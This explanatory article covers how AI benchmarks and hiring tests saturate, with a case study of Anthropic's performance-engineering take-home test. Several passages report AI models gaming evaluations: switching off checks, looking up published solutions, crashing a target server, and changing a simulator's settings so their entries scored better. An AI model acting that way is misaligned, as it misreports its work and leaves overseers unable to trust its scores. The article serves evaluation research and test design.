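# Benchmark saturation: designing tests that AI models do not already pass

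## How a test is overtaken by the models it meets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and regulators look at them when deciding what a model is fit for. Employers use a similar tool, the take-home test, which a job candidate completes alone within a set time. Both kinds of test help with a choice only while they have discriminating power, the ability to distinguish stronger test-takers from weaker ones, and they lose it as language models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and found that the top scores on 29 of them were too close together to help much in choosing among the best models.

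### The parts of a test

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of programming skill, has 500 tasks. Each task gives the model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a change to the code, which is then graded by automatic checks hidden from the model. Some checks fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, while others confirm that nothing else has broken. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model gets credit for a task only if every check passes. The score is the share of tasks the model passes.

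A score can also be a count of errors, seconds or the steps a processor needs, and some of these counts have no fixed maximum. Most tests also have a time limit. For a person it is set in hours, and for a model it is usually a cap on computing, attempts or money. Every score needs a comparison group, because 70% means little to someone who doesn't know whether the others got 40% or 95%.

A model's score also depends on how it is tested, because no one tests a model on its own. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, time and attempts. Both can change a score a lot, and so can the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI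 agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher who looked into the failures found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not separate the effect of the harness from that of the repairs, but either way the 42% understated what the model could do.

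What counts as a good result depends on what the test is for. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) distinguish three purposes: checking that a change to a system has broken nothing, ranking models so that a user can pick one, and finding out whether an ability exists. Ranking needs scores that spread out, so a test where every score is 100% is useless for it. Such a test can still serve the other two purposes, which involve checking whether something is present or absent. For example, a company that reruns old tasks before each release wants the system to pass them all.

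### Two ways to become obsolete

Imagine a benchmark of 200 short programming tasks. At first, the three best models pass 124, 142 and 160 tasks, so their ranking is clear. A year later, the three best pass 194, 195 and 196. Models' results vary between runs, so a one-task lead could easily disappear on a second run. Suppose also that the four tasks the best model fails have faulty answer keys that mark correct solutions as wrong. Then the benchmark has no headroom, which is the gap between the best current score and the highest attainable score.

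This is called saturation. A test becomes less able to distinguish the best models as their scores approach the highest attainable score. Akhtar and colleagues separate saturation from stagnation, where the best models score alike but well below that maximum. If the three leaders in the example had all stuck at 80 tasks out of 200, the cause might be a shared weakness, a noisy grader or too few tasks, and later models could spread the scores out again. Saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart in practice. The figure of 29 benchmarks comes from an index that depends on how closely the top scores cluster, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated.

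As a benchmark nears saturation, only its hardest tasks remain unsolved. Anthropic warns that a large improvement in a model can then appear as only a small increase in score.

A hiring test can become obsolete even if its scores have no upper limit. Suppose a games company gives candidates three hours to write a program that stacks blocks in a simulator, and scores them by the height of the tower. Candidates used to reach 40 to 90 storeys, but a new model given only the instructions reaches 100 in twenty minutes. Candidates who hand the task to the model now beat everyone who does the work themselves. Submissions cluster at 100, and the company can't tell excellent programmers from people who pasted in the model's answer. A tower of 300 storeys may well be possible, but that doesn't help the company choose among the applicants it has.

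This failure happens gradually. When the model could build only 60 storeys, any candidate who would have built fewer already did better by delegating to it. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes such a stage at Anthropic, where by May 2025 over half the candidates for one engineering job would have done better to delegate its take-home test. A test can still work when the model outscores every unaided person, provided that candidates may use the model and the good ones can improve on its result. If skilled programmers steer the model to 130 storeys while the rest submit its 100, the company can still tell them apart. The test fails once candidates score higher by leaving the task to the model than by working on it themselves.

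Benchmark saturation can be good news. If the test was valid, meaning its score reflected the ability it was said to measure, then models that all pass it have gained that ability, and Akhtar and colleagues treat this as real progress. The old tasks can then be used to check that later versions haven't lost it. The employer in the example, however, still has a job to fill, even though it has learned something about the model.

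### Solved before it is designed

A test takes weeks or months to build, because someone has to write the tasks, solve them, check the grader and try the test on a few people. The designer usually sets the difficulty at the start, based on what models can do at that time. Models improve in the meantime, so when the draft is finished, a model may already be able to pass it, before any candidate has taken it or any developer has reported a score.

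Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. In the Epoch AI interview *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he considers the possibility that models completely saturate a benchmark on the day of its release because its makers began work four months earlier. This had partly happened to his colleague Tom Adamczewski, who was building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an AI system has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but whose source code it cannot read. He had meant it to be very hard, but by the time of the interview, before the benchmark's release, models had saturated many of the tasks from the early phase of the project. The hardest task he was sure they could do was rebuilding a text converter whose original has about 16,000 lines of code. He guesses that a programmer without AI would need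 several weeks for it, though nobody has timed one.

Burnham thinks a benchmark that is already saturated when it is released is still useful, because it measures an improvement that people had only sensed. This is a fair defence of a benchmark meant to record what models can do, but a weaker one for a benchmark meant to rank next year's models, and it fails for a hiring test. Anthropic had to drop a draft replacement for its take-home hiring test because a model solved it before any candidate had seen it.

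Keeping tests ahead of models is probably getting harder. For years, designers could rely on text-only tasks that a computer could grade easily and an expert could finish in a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares this approach obsolete and proposes dropping at least one of those features, which would take more time and money. But models have more time to catch up when a test takes longer to build.

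Test designers who work for a model's developer can try a draft test on a pre-release model months before the public can use it, which warns them if the test will soon be too easy. Outside designers mostly have to guess how well the next model will do.

### Why scores rise

Scores on a test can rise because models have become more capable, because they saw the test's content in training, or because they found shortcuts in the test. If models are more capable, the designer needs harder tasks. If they saw the content in training, new tasks of the same difficulty may be enough. If they found a shortcut, the designer may be able to keep the existing tasks and improve only the grader.

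A model with real ability can also do tasks it has never seen. How far that ability extends is a question of validity, and it is easy to overstate. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues note that finishing a sudoku puzzle fast shows real skill at sudoku but is weak evidence of intelligence. In their review of more than 400 benchmarks, about half of the papers did not clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure. Burnham makes a similar point about GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He is fairly sure that models that do well on it can answer other questions of that kind, but whether they can do science is a separate question.

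Models are exposed to public tests because developers train them on vast quantities of public text and code that include those tests. OpenAI compares this to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. The students may not memorise anything, but they will still do better than students who saw nothing. One SWE-bench Verified task can be passed only by code that uses a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report never requires. The written reasoning of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got all three to reproduce either the original repair or exact details of the problem text for certain tasks.

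*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides newer and more direct evidence. It examines four public base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training, by letting each model answer a test question and then keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers and in one case with the original typing error. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The paper then rescores each model, marking every reproduced item wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and it drops from first of the four models to last. This correction is harsh, since the model could surely have solved some of those items without having memorized them, but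 that does not easily account for the gap between the models.

A developer can also train towards a benchmark without using its actual items, by practising on imitations or tuning answers to the expected format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes this from training on leaked items and tests for it by altering familiar tasks. On 89 coding tasks with changed requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Part of such a drop may occur because altering a task can make it harder for every model. In Xiao and Cheng's (2026) *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, the models used as a clean baseline lost about 21 percentage points on HellaSwag, a benchmark of sentence endings, when the items were only reworded. A drop on altered tasks is therefore evidence of training towards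 the benchmark only when compared with the drop of a model that had no exposure to it.

The harm from exposure depends on what the test is for. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, once with the original items and once with paraphrases. The two rankings were almost identical, with no model moving more than three places. If every model has seen the test to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the ranking holds, but the scores are misleading as proof of an ability. The models in the study date from the generations of Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, and the ERNIE result suggests that exposure is no longer so even. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that exposure can be uneven. When they added a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the answers to one of the benchmarks, it fell 17 places once paraphrases replaced the original wording.

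Models can sometimes pass a test by a shortcut, without the ability it is meant to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from the airline section of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Some requests there are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that returned an empty answer to every task passed 38% of them, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of its day, passed 35%. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, which requires that a test-taker can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They also define outcome validity, which requires that the grader reports success exactly when the task is done. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws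 in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

Capable models find shortcuts that designers overlook. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the records of past tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. They found models looking up published solutions on the internet and switching off the checks in coding tasks. In the centre's own version of a cybersecurity benchmark, models crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the particular weakness they were meant to, and 4.8% of the records showed a success achieved that way. On two other benchmarks the rates were 0.3% or less. All of these figures are lower bounds. A background page from NIST, the centre's parent agency, adds that the score is wrong if the solution bypasses what the evaluator meant to test, whether or not the model broke a rule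 or understood that it was cheating.

The score looks the same whichever cause produced it. Anthropic's internal rule is therefore not to take a result at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts, the full records of what the model did.

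## One hiring test in three versions: Anthropic's performance engineering task

Anthropic has rewritten its hiring test for performance engineers twice, both times because a new Claude model did as well as most or all of the applicants. Performance engineers make programs run faster on particular chips, and a company that spends heavily on chips needs many such engineers. Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance engineering team, designed all three versions and described them in January 2026. He is open about what failed, but his post is almost the only source on how the test worked in hiring. It describes one company testing its own models, and it ends by inviting readers to apply. Anthropic has published the old task, so outsiders can check how models score on it, but they have no access to the candidates' results.

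### Why a take-home test

In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus. It had secured large new clusters of chips but had too few engineers to make good use of them. Hume posted on Twitter asking people to email the company, and more promising candidates replied than its interviewers had time to see, so he spent two weeks designing a take-home test to screen them.

A normal 50-minute interview is too short for much of this work, because an engineer first has to understand a system that someone else built and sometimes has to write a tool to see what is going wrong inside it. Hume gave candidates four hours in their own editor, with nobody watching. He also let them use AI, although Anthropic usually asks candidates to do take-home tests without it. They would use AI in the job, and he expected a problem of several hours to be too long for a model to solve completely, an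 expectation that led to most of the later trouble with the test.

The problem had to resemble the job without requiring specialist knowledge, since good engineers can learn the specifics later. Hume also wanted it to be fun and to produce a wide range of scores. If a problem requires one clever idea, scores depend a lot on who happens to think of it during the test. So he looked for a problem with more possible improvements than even a strong candidate could make in the time allowed.

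### A chip that does not exist

Candidates speed up a program for an imaginary chip, which Hume simulated in Python and gave features similar to those of TPUs, Google's AI chips. The score is the number of clock cycles, or steps, the simulated chip takes to finish the work, so lower is better.

The chip can calculate only with numbers in its scratchpad, a small memory that holds 1,536 of them. All other data stays in main memory until the program fetches it. Ordinary processors automatically keep recently used data in a fast cache, but here the programmer has to decide what to fetch and when to overwrite it.

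A vector instruction does the same operation on eight numbers at once. Adding eight pairs of numbers takes one instruction instead of eight if the numbers are next to each other in the scratchpad.

The chip can also run many instructions in the same cycle, and instruction packing means filling each cycle as full as possible. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), a programmer's account of solving the task, lists what fits in one cycle: 12 ordinary calculations, 6 vector calculations, 2 loads from main memory, 2 stores to it, and 1 instruction that directs the program or chooses between values. In a traditional processor, the hardware works out which instructions can run together. In *anthropic performance takehome*, trirpi explains that on this chip, software has to plan this in advance. In the test, the candidate writes that software. An instruction can't use a result that another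 instruction produces in the same cycle, so some steps always have to wait until a later cycle.

The program sends 256 numbers down a binary tree, a structure in which each point has two branches below it. The tree has 11 levels and 2,047 points. At each point, the program combines the travelling number with the number stored there and scrambles the result with a fixed procedure. The number goes left if the result is even and right if it is odd. Each number does this 16 times, returning to the top whenever it reaches the bottom. Hume avoided a problem from deep learning because most performance engineers had not worked in that field.

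In the published version, the starting program does everything one step at a time and takes 147,734 cycles. Good solutions take fewer than 1,500. Vector instructions and packing account for much of the gain, but loads then seem to set a minimum of 2,048 cycles. The program loads a stored value 16 times for each of the 256 numbers, which makes 4,096 loads, and it can do only two per cycle.

The program can get around this limit because the top levels of the tree hold few values. At the top, all 256 numbers need the same stored value, so the program can load it once. The next three levels have only two, four and eight possible values. The program can keep these in the scratchpad and use a choosing instruction to pick the right one for each number. In 16 moves, each number passes through the top four levels twice, so this trick removes eight of the 16 rounds of loading. The remaining 2,048 loads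 take 1,024 cycles.

But only one of the choosing instructions fits in each cycle. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, another outside analysis, identifies the real difficulty as choosing and scheduling the instructions at the same time, so that no part of the chip holds up the others in any of about a thousand cycles. It claims that a result below 1,000 cycles is possible. The test therefore has the depth Hume wanted, because a candidate can stop at almost any point and still have a meaningful score.

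### Version 1: four hours

In the first version, the chip also had several cores, which are processors that work in parallel. Candidates first had to find a bug in the program, then spread the work across the cores as a warm-up. After that, they chose whether to move on to vector instructions or packing.

One person from the Twitter group scored far above everyone else. He joined in early February 2024, immediately began speeding up programs, and worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Over the next year and a half, about 1,000 people completed the test. Dozens of them now work at Anthropic, and the test helped the company hire most of its current performance team. Several of the best performers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and Hume says their results made Anthropic confident enough to hire them despite their limited experience. Many candidates kept working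 past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves. Some of the strongest wrote small compilers that did the packing for them.

This evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the test's validity. Hume gives no figures comparing test scores with later job performance. Anthropic also knows only how the people it hired turned out, and some of those it rejected might have done just as well. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* calls the task "an OK proxy" for a compiler engineer's work. The task leaves out several familiar difficulties of that work, such as branching programs, instructions that take more than one cycle, and cache effects.

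Claude models had already solved one of Hume's earlier interview questions. In 2023 Anthropic's live interviews relied on common programming tasks, which were familiar to early Claude models and easy for them to solve. Hume therefore wrote a question based on a niche problem from his own work that required problem solving more than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live interview questions are no harder for AI.

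The take-home test remained useful for longer. By the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In May 2025 Hume tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which wrote a faster program than almost anyone had written in four hours. The test could still be used to identify the few people who did better than the model. Hume treats the model's result as real ability, and the test was not public at the time, although a leaked solution is a possible explanation because so many candidates had seen the task.

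### Version 2: two hours, from where Claude got stuck

The first fix was easy because no one could explore the whole problem in four hours. Hume had Claude Opus 4 work on the task and started the new version at the point where it began to struggle. Candidates now received a program that ran in 18,532 cycles. According to the notes Anthropic (2026) published with the task, that is about eight times faster than the slow program in the public release.

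Hume also wrote cleaner starter code and added features to the chip, so that candidates had more to find as they got further into the problem. He removed the multiple cores because Claude had already solved that part, and it slowed candidates down without revealing much about them. The time limit fell from four hours to two because people had trouble finding four free hours, which delayed hiring by weeks. The new version gave more weight to clever ideas and less to debugging and the amount of code a candidate could write.

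This version worked for several months. Then Hume gave the task to a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and watched it work in Claude Code for two hours. The model reached the passing score in less than an hour. It then concluded, as most people do, that the speed of main memory allowed nothing better, and stopped. Hume told it what cycle count was possible, and after some thought it found the trick. By the end of the two hours, it had matched the best score any candidate had achieved in that time.

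He doesn't describe the obstacle, but it was probably the limit on loads explained above, since the way around both depends on the structure of the problem. He told the model only that a better answer existed, not how to reach it, and that was enough to get it past the obstacle. A candidate who suspected there was a better answer could have given the same hint in one sentence, without knowing how to do the work.

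Hume then ran the model in an internal harness that lets it use more computing power on the problem. It beat the best two-hour human result within two hours and kept improving when it had more time. He doesn't say whether it received a target in those runs too. Anthropic was about to release a model so capable that candidates would do best to let it do the whole test. Some colleagues wanted to ban AI and others wanted to pass only candidates who clearly beat it, but Hume decided to write a new problem.

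### A replacement that failed

The new problem came from one of Hume's harder optimizations at Anthropic, transposing data on a TPU. Transposing a table turns its rows into columns, which is easy on paper but awkward on a chip whose memory is split into banks. Each bank can serve only so many requests at once, and when too many go to the same bank, some have to wait, which engineers call a bank conflict. Hume simplified the problem for a simulated machine, and Claude wrote the code for it in less than a day.

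Claude Opus 4.5 then found a solution that Hume hadn't thought of, which was to rearrange the whole calculation instead of the data. That would not have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. On the second attempt, Claude made progress but missed the most efficient solution, and Hume thought he had his new test. He still had doubts, so he tried again with "ultrathink", a Claude Code feature that gives the model a larger budget for reasoning. This time Claude solved the problem and even used the tricks for avoiding bank conflicts, so candidates could have beaten the test by changing one setting.

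Hume thinks he chose the wrong subject. He had worked out his own solution from first principles, but engineers on many kinds of chip have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts, so Claude had plenty of training material about them.

### Version 3: puzzles on a tiny machine

For the next attempt, Hume looked for something out of distribution, meaning unlike the material a model was trained on. This conflicted with his aim of making the test resemble the job, so he gave up the resemblance. He took the idea from the games of Zachtronics, in which players program odd and very restricted machines. In one of them, *Shenzhen I/O*, a program runs on several small chips that communicate with each other. Each chip holds about ten instructions and can store one or two numbers. A player who has no room left to store a fact can sometimes encode it in which part of the program is running. For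 example, a program might run one loop while a light is on and another while it is off, so it doesn't need to store the light's state as a number.

Version 3 consists of such puzzles. Candidates have a tiny instruction set and try to solve each puzzle in as few instructions as possible. Hume first wrote one puzzle of medium to hard difficulty, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed it. He then wrote more and had colleagues check that people who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still outperform Claude. The starter code reports only whether a solution is valid. Candidates who want to watch their program run can add print statements or ask an AI model to build a debugger, which takes a few minutes. The test also measures their judgement about such tools.

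It is less certain why Claude failed. The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* states as fact that such tasks barely appear in Claude's training data. Hume designed the puzzles on that theory, but he reports no experiment that tests it. He also doesn't say whether Claude had the larger reasoning budget with which it had beaten his previous attempt. The puzzles may also favor people who have played these games, which conflicts with his original aim of requiring no special knowledge.

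Hume calls the early results promising. Scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' earlier work, and one of his most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate so far. Hume does not report the correlation or the number of candidates. He thinks scores may depend less on luck than in the original test, because a candidate who gets stuck on one puzzle can still do well on the others. But he regrets that the new test is less realistic. His team now spends its time on hard debugging, system design, checking that systems work correctly and simplifying Claude's code, and he knows of no objective way to test these skills without a lot of time or shared background.

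### What the cycle counts show

Hume published six results for Claude models. All of them come from version 2, with its start at 18,532 cycles.

| Cycles | Model | Time and set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | many hours in Anthropic's harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | a casual Claude Code session |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | many more than 2 hours |
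| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | many hours in an improved harness |

The best human result in two hours was about 1,790 cycles, about the same as in the casual session. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore either equals the best candidate or beats that candidate by more than 400 cycles, depending on how long it works and in what harness. If the casual session also lasted about two hours, the harness alone seems to have saved about 200 cycles. Another nine and a half hours saved 92 more, and the improved harness saved a further 124. Later savings are harder to make because less waste remains.

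Extra time can also make up for a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with many more than two hours, finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with two. But extra time doesn't always help. Claude Opus 4 worked for many hours and got only to 2,164 cycles, just above the 2,048 that the loads need if a program fetches every value separately. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* reports a similar result for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, run in a harness that repeatedly alters programs and builds on the results. The model reached 2,160 cycles in about 30 minutes, for $3, and barely improved in the next two hours. Probably neither model made enough use of the trick with the top of the tree. Until a model finds that trick, more hours mostly go into polishing a program that can't get much faster.

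Time and set-up also largely explain why two statements from Anthropic differ. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the launch announcement of November 2025, claims that the model "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the two-hour limit, while Hume writes that it matched the best candidates. According to a footnote in the announcement, the higher score came from a method that gives the model several tries and selects among them, and the model matched the best candidates in a single Claude Code session.

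According to the same footnote, the model matched the best candidate ever when it worked in Claude Code without a time limit. This is harder to reconcile with Hume's statement that the fastest human solution is well ahead of anything Claude had achieved, even with many hours of computing. Most likely, the footnote refers to the best candidate under the two-hour limit and Hume refers to people who took as long as they liked, but neither text makes this clear. Anthropic also doesn't mention in the announcement that the best two-hour candidate made heavy use of Claude 4. The headline therefore compares a new model with a person using an older one, and Anthropic has given no best score for someone working without AI.

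### Scores since the test became public

In January 2026 Anthropic publicly released the old task with no time limit, and invited people who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code, ideally with a résumé. The release starts from the slow program but uses version 2's chip, so its scores are comparable with those in the table.

On the first day, every entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid. Anthropic found that in each case a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. One kind of cheating restores the multicore part of the problem, which Hume had removed. The simulator's code still supports several cores, but a setting limits the chip to one. A model finds this code, writes a program for several cores, gets no speedup, and then changes the setting as if it were fixing a bug.

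Honest solutions soon followed. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* describes how one programmer got to 1,218 cycles by February, after writing a small compiler to do the packing. *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* (2026) describes how another person reached 1,524 in four days. Prithvish Baidya describes how tinygrad, an existing software project, reached 1,340 with a fairly generic addition for the new chip. The company behind tinygrad then offered interviews to people who could beat that score.

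*Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* describes how someone who at first understood none of the terms used an AI chatbot as a teacher and reached a score of 1,474, just good enough to write to Anthropic. This could mean that the recruiting threshold is too low, or that the person learns the specifics quickly, which is what Hume was looking for. The score doesn't show how much of the work came from the person and how much from the chatbot.

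Two hours are now enough for other companies' models too. *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, a blog post from March 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 1,523 cycles in about two hours, in one session and without a special harness. It later stopped improving at 1,347 cycles, and Claude Opus 4.6 continued from there until it stopped improving at 1,280. The person running the experiment adapted an instruction file at the start and then typed about five short sentences, some of them just telling the model to keep going.

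The lowest model score on record is 999 cycles, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached in a single four-hour run. The score is reported in Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which accompanies a public leaderboard unaffiliated with Anthropic. The same page gives 1,378 for Claude Opus 4.8 in three hours. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, reached 1,990 cycles in three hours and 1,404 in 48, though the longer run also used a different method. Paradigm warns that these are single runs that others may not be able to repeat. Solutions and explanations had also been online for months by then, so a recent model may have been trained on them. The 999 score is therefore good evidence that the old task no longer challenges the best models, but weaker evidence that they could do as well on a new task of the same kind.

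Anthropic has kept the best human score secret, so it is unknown whether any model has passed it. In January the company said only that the score was substantially better than 1,363 cycles. The March blog post concludes that models could not yet beat it, but its writer could not have known that without the number. Fable 5's result is well below that of February's human solution, which took 1,218 cycles, so Hume's statement that experts stay ahead given unlimited time may no longer be true.

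Anthropic has not released the puzzles in Version 3, so outsiders have a harder time tracking how models do on them. Hume tested them on Claude Opus 4.5 and wrote that he was curious how long they would last. At least three stronger Claude models have come out since, but there seem to be no public results for any of them on the puzzles. Their progress on the old task doesn't show whether they can solve the puzzles, because Hume deliberately chose puzzles unlike that task.

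## Checking whether a test still separates those who take it

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart and are near the highest attainable score. Published scores are enough to check the first condition. Checking the second takes longer, because someone has to read the remaining failures and work out how many come from flawed tasks, where even a correct solution can fail.

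### Measuring the gap at the top

Akhtar and colleagues measure how close the top models' scores are with an index that runs from 0 to 1. They compare the highest score with the fifth highest. Either score could be off by luck, since another set of similar tasks would have given a slightly different result. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the share of tasks the model passed and n is the number of tasks. To get the standard error of the gap between the two scores, they square the two standard errors, add the squares and take the square root.

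Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, which is large when the gap is too wide for luck to explain. The index, exp(−R²), is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as R grows. Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins: very low saturation (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 or more).

They change the textbook formula in one way, replacing n, the number of tasks, with its square root, so 500 tasks count as about 22. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and with the full n the largest ones would almost never look saturated.

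Suppose the best model passes 95% of 500 tasks and the fifth-best passes 92%. The table shows the index for three ways of counting the tasks, all of which Akhtar and colleagues tried.

| Tasks counted | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (the full n) | 0.016 | 1.93 | 0.02 | low |
| about 22 (the square root) | 0.074 | 0.41 | 0.85 | high |
| 1 (size ignored) | 0.348 | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |

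The same scores on the same test can therefore be rated as low, high or very high saturation. Even the low result doesn't show that the models differ, because an R of 1.93 just misses 1.96, the usual threshold for 95% confidence. That threshold is also too lenient here, because it is meant for comparing two models chosen in advance. Even if all five models are equally good, the best and worst scores will differ by about 1.6 standard errors on average by chance, so a fair 95% test needs a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. The five models in the example may well be equal, so "high" is the better label.

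With the square root, a 500-task test falls in the high bin when the gap is below about 2.8 ordinary standard errors, which happens to be close to the fair threshold. But this limit rises with the number of tasks, from about 1.4 standard errors for 30 tasks to 6 for 10,000. A small test can therefore stay out of the high bin by luck, and a very large one can fall in it even though its top models clearly differ, so the index works best for tests of a few hundred tasks. For other sizes, it is safer to use the full n and require a gap of 2.7 standard errors. Even that is not enough for very large tests, because errors from faulty answer keys or different harnesses don't shrink as the number of tasks grows.

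Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their own results depend on such choices. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin when they replaced the square root with the full n, and 48.3% did when they used the top three models instead of the top five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed in either case, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but a label such as "high" means little without the formula used to assign it.

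Anyone who has the models' results on each task can compare them more precisely. In the example, the best model passed 475 tasks and the fifth passed 460. If the best model solved 20 tasks that the fifth missed, and missed 5 that the fifth solved, the gap is unlikely to be luck. If those numbers are 40 and 25, the gap is still 15 tasks but could easily be luck. The formula doesn't apply to scores that aren't shares of tasks, such as the cycle counts in Anthropic's hiring test, so the designer has to estimate their uncertainty from repeated runs.

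The index also leaves out half of the definition of saturation, because it doesn't measure how close the scores are to the highest attainable one. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of that maximum. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, got 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%. LiveBench may therefore have plenty of room for higher scores, unlike MATH-500, which has almost none, and Akhtar and colleagues suspect that progress on LiveBench has stagnated. Someone deciding whether to replace a test like LiveBench should first read the answers marked wrong. If the questions and grading are sound, a better model may still score clearly above the rest without any change to the test.

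### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues used this index, with a cut-off of 0.7, to find that 29 of 60 benchmarks had saturated. Fourteen of the 29 scored 0.9 or more. The study drew its benchmarks from much-cited research papers and from 61 reports in which large developers describe their models, taking a benchmark from the reports only if it appeared in at least five. It then added some to cover more languages and formats, and 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark. The selection favours widely used benchmarks, so the study has little bearing on a company's in-house test, which no outside developer is trying to do well on. The scores come largely from models of 2025, so the results for individual benchmarks are probably out of date.

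In total, 42.9% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years had saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though that difference could be due to chance. The figure for recent benchmarks matters more to a designer because it means about two in five stopped separating the best models within two years of release.

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together, a benchmark's age and its number of tasks were the most consistent predictors of its index. The effect of size is partly due to the formula for the index, which includes the number of tasks. If the test in the example had 8,000 tasks instead of 500 and every score stayed the same, its index would fall from 0.85 to 0.51. Larger tests do make smaller differences visible, but the study can't show how much they help beyond the effect of the formula.

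The link between a benchmark's age and its saturation is also hard to interpret. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores converge because developers keep optimising for the same fixed target. But models have also become more capable overall, and older benchmarks were written to challenge weaker models. Either could explain why older benchmarks are more saturated, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't identify the cause.

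Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping test questions private doesn't prevent saturation, and in their conference slides they list this protection among the myths they have busted. They don't mention in the slides that only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out even a large effect. If privacy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks saturated, and the comparison would then show no benefit.

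A private test can still saturate as models become more capable, but keeping its answers out of the training data makes a high score better evidence of ability.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that benchmarks written by experts resist saturation better. Crowdsourced benchmarks, written by large numbers of non-specialists, saturated more often, but they were also older. The researchers report less saturation among expert-written benchmarks of comparable age, but still name age as a confounding factor. In their joint analysis, who wrote the tasks did not consistently predict saturation.

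The study's examples are weak support too. It lists ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, among the expert-written benchmarks that are unsaturated, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version. The study also counts MATH-500, which has an index of 0.92, as expert-written. Experts may help mainly because they can write harder questions, in which case the difficulty protects the test.

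### How much each task contributes

A total score hides which tasks are doing the work. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, describes each task separately. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply its two-parameter version to language models. The chance that a test-taker passes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

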